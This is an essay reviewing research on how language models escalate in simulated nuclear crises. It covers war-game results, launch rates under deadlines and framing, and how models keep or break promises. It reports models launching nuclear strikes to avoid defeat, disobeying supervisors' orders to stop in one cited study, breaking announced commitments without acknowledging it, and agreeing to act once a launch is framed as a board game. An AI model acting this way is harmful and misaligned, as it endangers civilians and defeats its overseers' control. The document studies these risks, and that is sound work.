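GPT-5.2 held back less when it faced a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn and wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It launched a tactical strike and won.

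In people, waiting tends to weaken the urge to punish. GPT-5.2 may instead have held back because it could repeat a threat while turns remained, which it could no longer do at the deadline. If so, an opponent who stalled GPT-5.2 would gain time but still be at risk.

Gemini was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war. It did so on the fourth turn of a game whose instructions told both players that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation".

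None of the models chose any of the eight actions that conceded something, even a symbolic gesture. The mildest action they took was to return their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, in about 7% of their choices. Payne found the lack of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming".

Believing each other didn't make the models more careful. When Claude played itself, both sides rated the other as highly credible, and they reached nuclear use on the fourth turn. Ratings were also high when GPT-5.2 played itself, but neither side used a nuclear weapon in 40 turns. These are single games, but they suggest that a reputation for following through restrains an opponent only if the opponent has a safe alternative to fighting.

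### How much the game decided

Payne's game gave a model that was simply trying to win little reason to concede, which makes the missing concessions less puzzling. A side that conceded lost territory to any opponent that did not, and losing enough territory meant losing the game. Lives saved did not count toward the score. Several scenarios also warned that backing down would make allies defect or encourage new challengers.

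The scoring also rewarded nuclear use. A threat to destroy cities counted in full only after one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon. Until then, it counted for no more than a lesser nuclear threat.

Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadlines can't be fully separated from the rest of the scenarios, because those with deadlines tended to describe more desperate situations. In one, the players read that if they faced national annihilation, "all options must be considered".

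The contrast between Claude and GPT-5.2 at the top of the scale is also weaker than it looks. Payne's game included random accidents, which could replace a nuclear-level action with one to three steps more extreme. The forum post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that accidents could only escalate and that they caused two of the three all-out wars. Both times GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, a final warning before a strategic strike in one game and several tactical strikes in the other.

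Claude may have been luckier than GPT-5.2. It stopped at the threat to destroy cities ten times, and all-out war was two steps further up. If each threat had a 10% chance of an accident, and accidents were equally likely to escalate the conflict by one, two or three steps, the chance of at least one all-out war in ten threats was about 50%. Neither model chose all-out war deliberately, so the accidents aren't evidence that GPT-5.2 was more willing to launch one.

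In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) got a much calmer result than Payne when they let AI players set their own goals and describe their moves freely. Two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute avoided war, though they did carry out nuclear demonstrations. They avoided it again after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The researchers then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players started using nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results.

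Panda and Reddie (2026) blame the training data in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. Much published writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve. Governments overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and they rarely publish their private doubts. A model trained on this material would learn how leaders make threats, but little about how they decide not to carry them out. This could explain the missing concessions, but it doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.2 behaved so differently with a deadline, since its training data was the same in every game.

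A larger study used no scoring. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend an action for a real country in a crisis, putting each question to them five times. The models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat, or nuclear force. In the crisis scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

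Jensen and colleagues also added sentences saying that the country's survival was in danger and mentioning a possible strategic nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 then chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons only 4.2 percentage points more often, and five of the eight models showed no significant change. Talk of danger alone therefore seems to have affected GPT-5.2 much less than being about to lose at a deadline, although the two studies are very different.

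These models were far more likely to recommend threats than strikes, but the benchmark didn't test what a model would recommend if its threat failed. That answer might also have varied by chance, since in 24% of the crisis questions the same model chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others.

### Compassion, a trained rule or a calculation

A model could hold back for different reasons that lead to the same behavior until it comes under pressure. If it has something like compassion, the number of people who would die should matter to it even when nobody can retaliate. If it has learned a rule against an act, it should refuse however much it stands to lose, but it may not recognise the act when someone describes it differently. If it is only calculating, its restraint should disappear as soon as it expects to do better by striking.

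GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines looks mostly like calculation. Payne suggests that calculation was mixed with a reluctance to escalate, which came from training on human raters' preferences and which only a strong enough reason could overcome. As evidence that some reluctance remained, Payne cites GPT-5.2's statement that its tactical strikes were "strictly limited to military targets". But the model had chosen tactical strikes from a list of options, so it may partly have been paraphrasing the option's wording.

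Claude's refusal to go beyond threatening cities looks more like a rule. It lost four games with deadlines and never tried all-out war to avoid defeat. But in at least one of them it didn't expect to lose. With two turns left it held a large lead and described itself as "close to total victory", and then GPT-5.2 threatened its cities and won. A better test would tell the model that it will certainly lose unless it launches an all-out war.

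Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, ran a test much like this. Two fictional countries compete for a resource, and only the model's side has nuclear weapons. It is the last round, so launching guarantees victory and the other side can't retaliate. The instructions never mention civilians or morality. Touchent varied whether the model's side was far behind, level or far ahead, and ran each version 30 times. These are some of the launch rates in English:

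| | Far behind | Level | Far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |

GPT-5.2 destroyed the other country every time, even when it would have won without doing so. If compassion or a rule against nuclear weapons had held it back in Payne's open-ended games, we would expect some sign of that here. Fear of retaliation or of a wider war better explains its restraint in those games.

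Claude Opus 4.6 must have given weight to something besides winning, or it would have launched every time. But whatever restrained it when the sides were level mostly stopped doing so when it was losing. The number of victims was the same in both cases, so the restraint was neither a firm rule nor a compassion that always came first. The model behaved as if harming them was acceptable to avoid defeat but not to make victory certain. Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, comes closest to following a rule, since it launched only 10% of the time when it was losing.

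Touchent also searched the models' reasoning for moral language. When Sonnet 4.6 was far ahead, its reasoning included words about morality, civilian deaths or excessive force in 13 of the 30 English runs. It launched in 1 of those 13 runs and in 11 of the other 17. The words may not have caused the restraint, because the same process produced both.

Changing the language a model reasons in gives better evidence. When Touchent told Sonnet 4.6 to reason in English, it launched in 93% of runs where it was far ahead. When the English instructions told it to reason in Japanese, this fell to 37%. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned the human cost, and Touchent suggests this is because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses on their victims. Similarly, a person's willingness to punish can depend on whose suffering they have in mind. But the effect was weak when the model was far behind.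 In the main experiment, it then launched 97% of the time in English and 90% in Japanese.

The pressure in this experiment came only from a board game. Touchent also set the models to low reasoning effort, so they may have thought less about the victims than they would in a longer deliberation.

### Refusal in place of mercy

Touchent presented the decision as a move in a game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and such refusals could provide some of the restraint that compassion provides in people. An offence can weaken compassion, but a model that refuses to help kill civilians should refuse whether or not the civilians' government has just broken an agreement.

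But a trained refusal depends on the model recognising what it is being asked to do, and presenting the launch as a board game was enough to get all nine models to take part. Jensen and colleagues presented their questions as policy analysis and also got few refusals. GLM-4.7, the model that most often failed to give a usable answer, refused outright only five times in about 47,500 responses. A person who pities the victims would still pity them if someone called the decision an exercise, as long as the person knew the victims were real.

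A model that refuses also tends to do so when it first gets the request, whereas pity can stop a person from carrying out a threat they have already made. If the model agrees to play a threatener, it may not treat the later decision to carry out the threat as something to refuse. Surrogate goals direct the threat at something less harmful from the start, so they don't depend on the model recognising the harm at the last moment.

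A direct order to stop may not be enough either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations by Xu and colleagues in which models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. Better reasoning did not solve the problem. The 12 models included Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and o1, which are now old.

Most models seem to stop short of all-out nuclear war. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports simulations in which nuclear strikes were usually limited and aimed at military targets, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses or further bargaining. Payne's games also mostly stopped short of all-out nuclear war. But in Touchent's experiment, where launching eliminated the other country, five of the nine models launched in most runs, whatever the score. Perhaps models avoid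 all-out war mainly when the other side can strike back with nuclear weapons.

### Fading anger, guilt and agents that stop running

A model may have no lasting anger, but it can lose its record of an offence. In Payne's game, each model saw what its opponent had signalled and done over the last five turns. Serious betrayals stayed on record for longer, but lost about 15% of their weight every turn. Payne built this in to imitate human memory, so any forgiveness it produced came from the game's design. Developers likewise decide how long an agent at work keeps a record of being defied.

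The evidence that AI agents have anything like guilt is weak. In the guilt model, punishing someone feels worse the more they were counting on mercy, so guilt should discourage attacks on opponents who expect restraint. Under deadlines, GPT-5.2 attacked opponents that had learned to expect it. Just before one of these attacks, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would avoid nuclear weapons and order an all-out conventional mobilisation. However, a war game may be a poor test of guilt because the opponent is an enemy, and human leaders also take advantage of surprise.

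Promises are a better test, because people who break them tend to feel guilty. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in simple games where each agent publicly announced its move and could then make a different one. The agents broke their word in about 57% of scenarios, and most of the models did so without acknowledging it in their reasoning. By contrast, all ten people who made explicit promises in Ellingsen and Johannesson's experiment kept them. The games were too different for a direct comparison, but the models showed little sign of anything like guilt.

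*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up using repeated games, compared agents' private plans, public announcements and final actions. When agents broke their word, they had usually planned to in advance. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and go back on almost every announcement in another, and some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as empty talk. If this carries over to threats, an agent's record in one setting is a poor guide to what it will do in another, and a model that takes its own threats seriously may misjudge one that doesn't.

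An agent may also fail to carry out a threat because it is no longer running. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines whether agents that promise to do something later will still be running when the time comes, and the same problem applies to threats. Suppose an agent writes to a customer, "If you haven't paid by Friday, I will report you." If the agent runs only when someone opens a conversation and has no way to schedule tasks, nothing will happen on Friday. The customer can't tell this from the message, so the threat may work anyway. But if the customer ignores it and someone reopens the conversation a month later, the agent will find the threat still in the conversation and the bill still unpaid.
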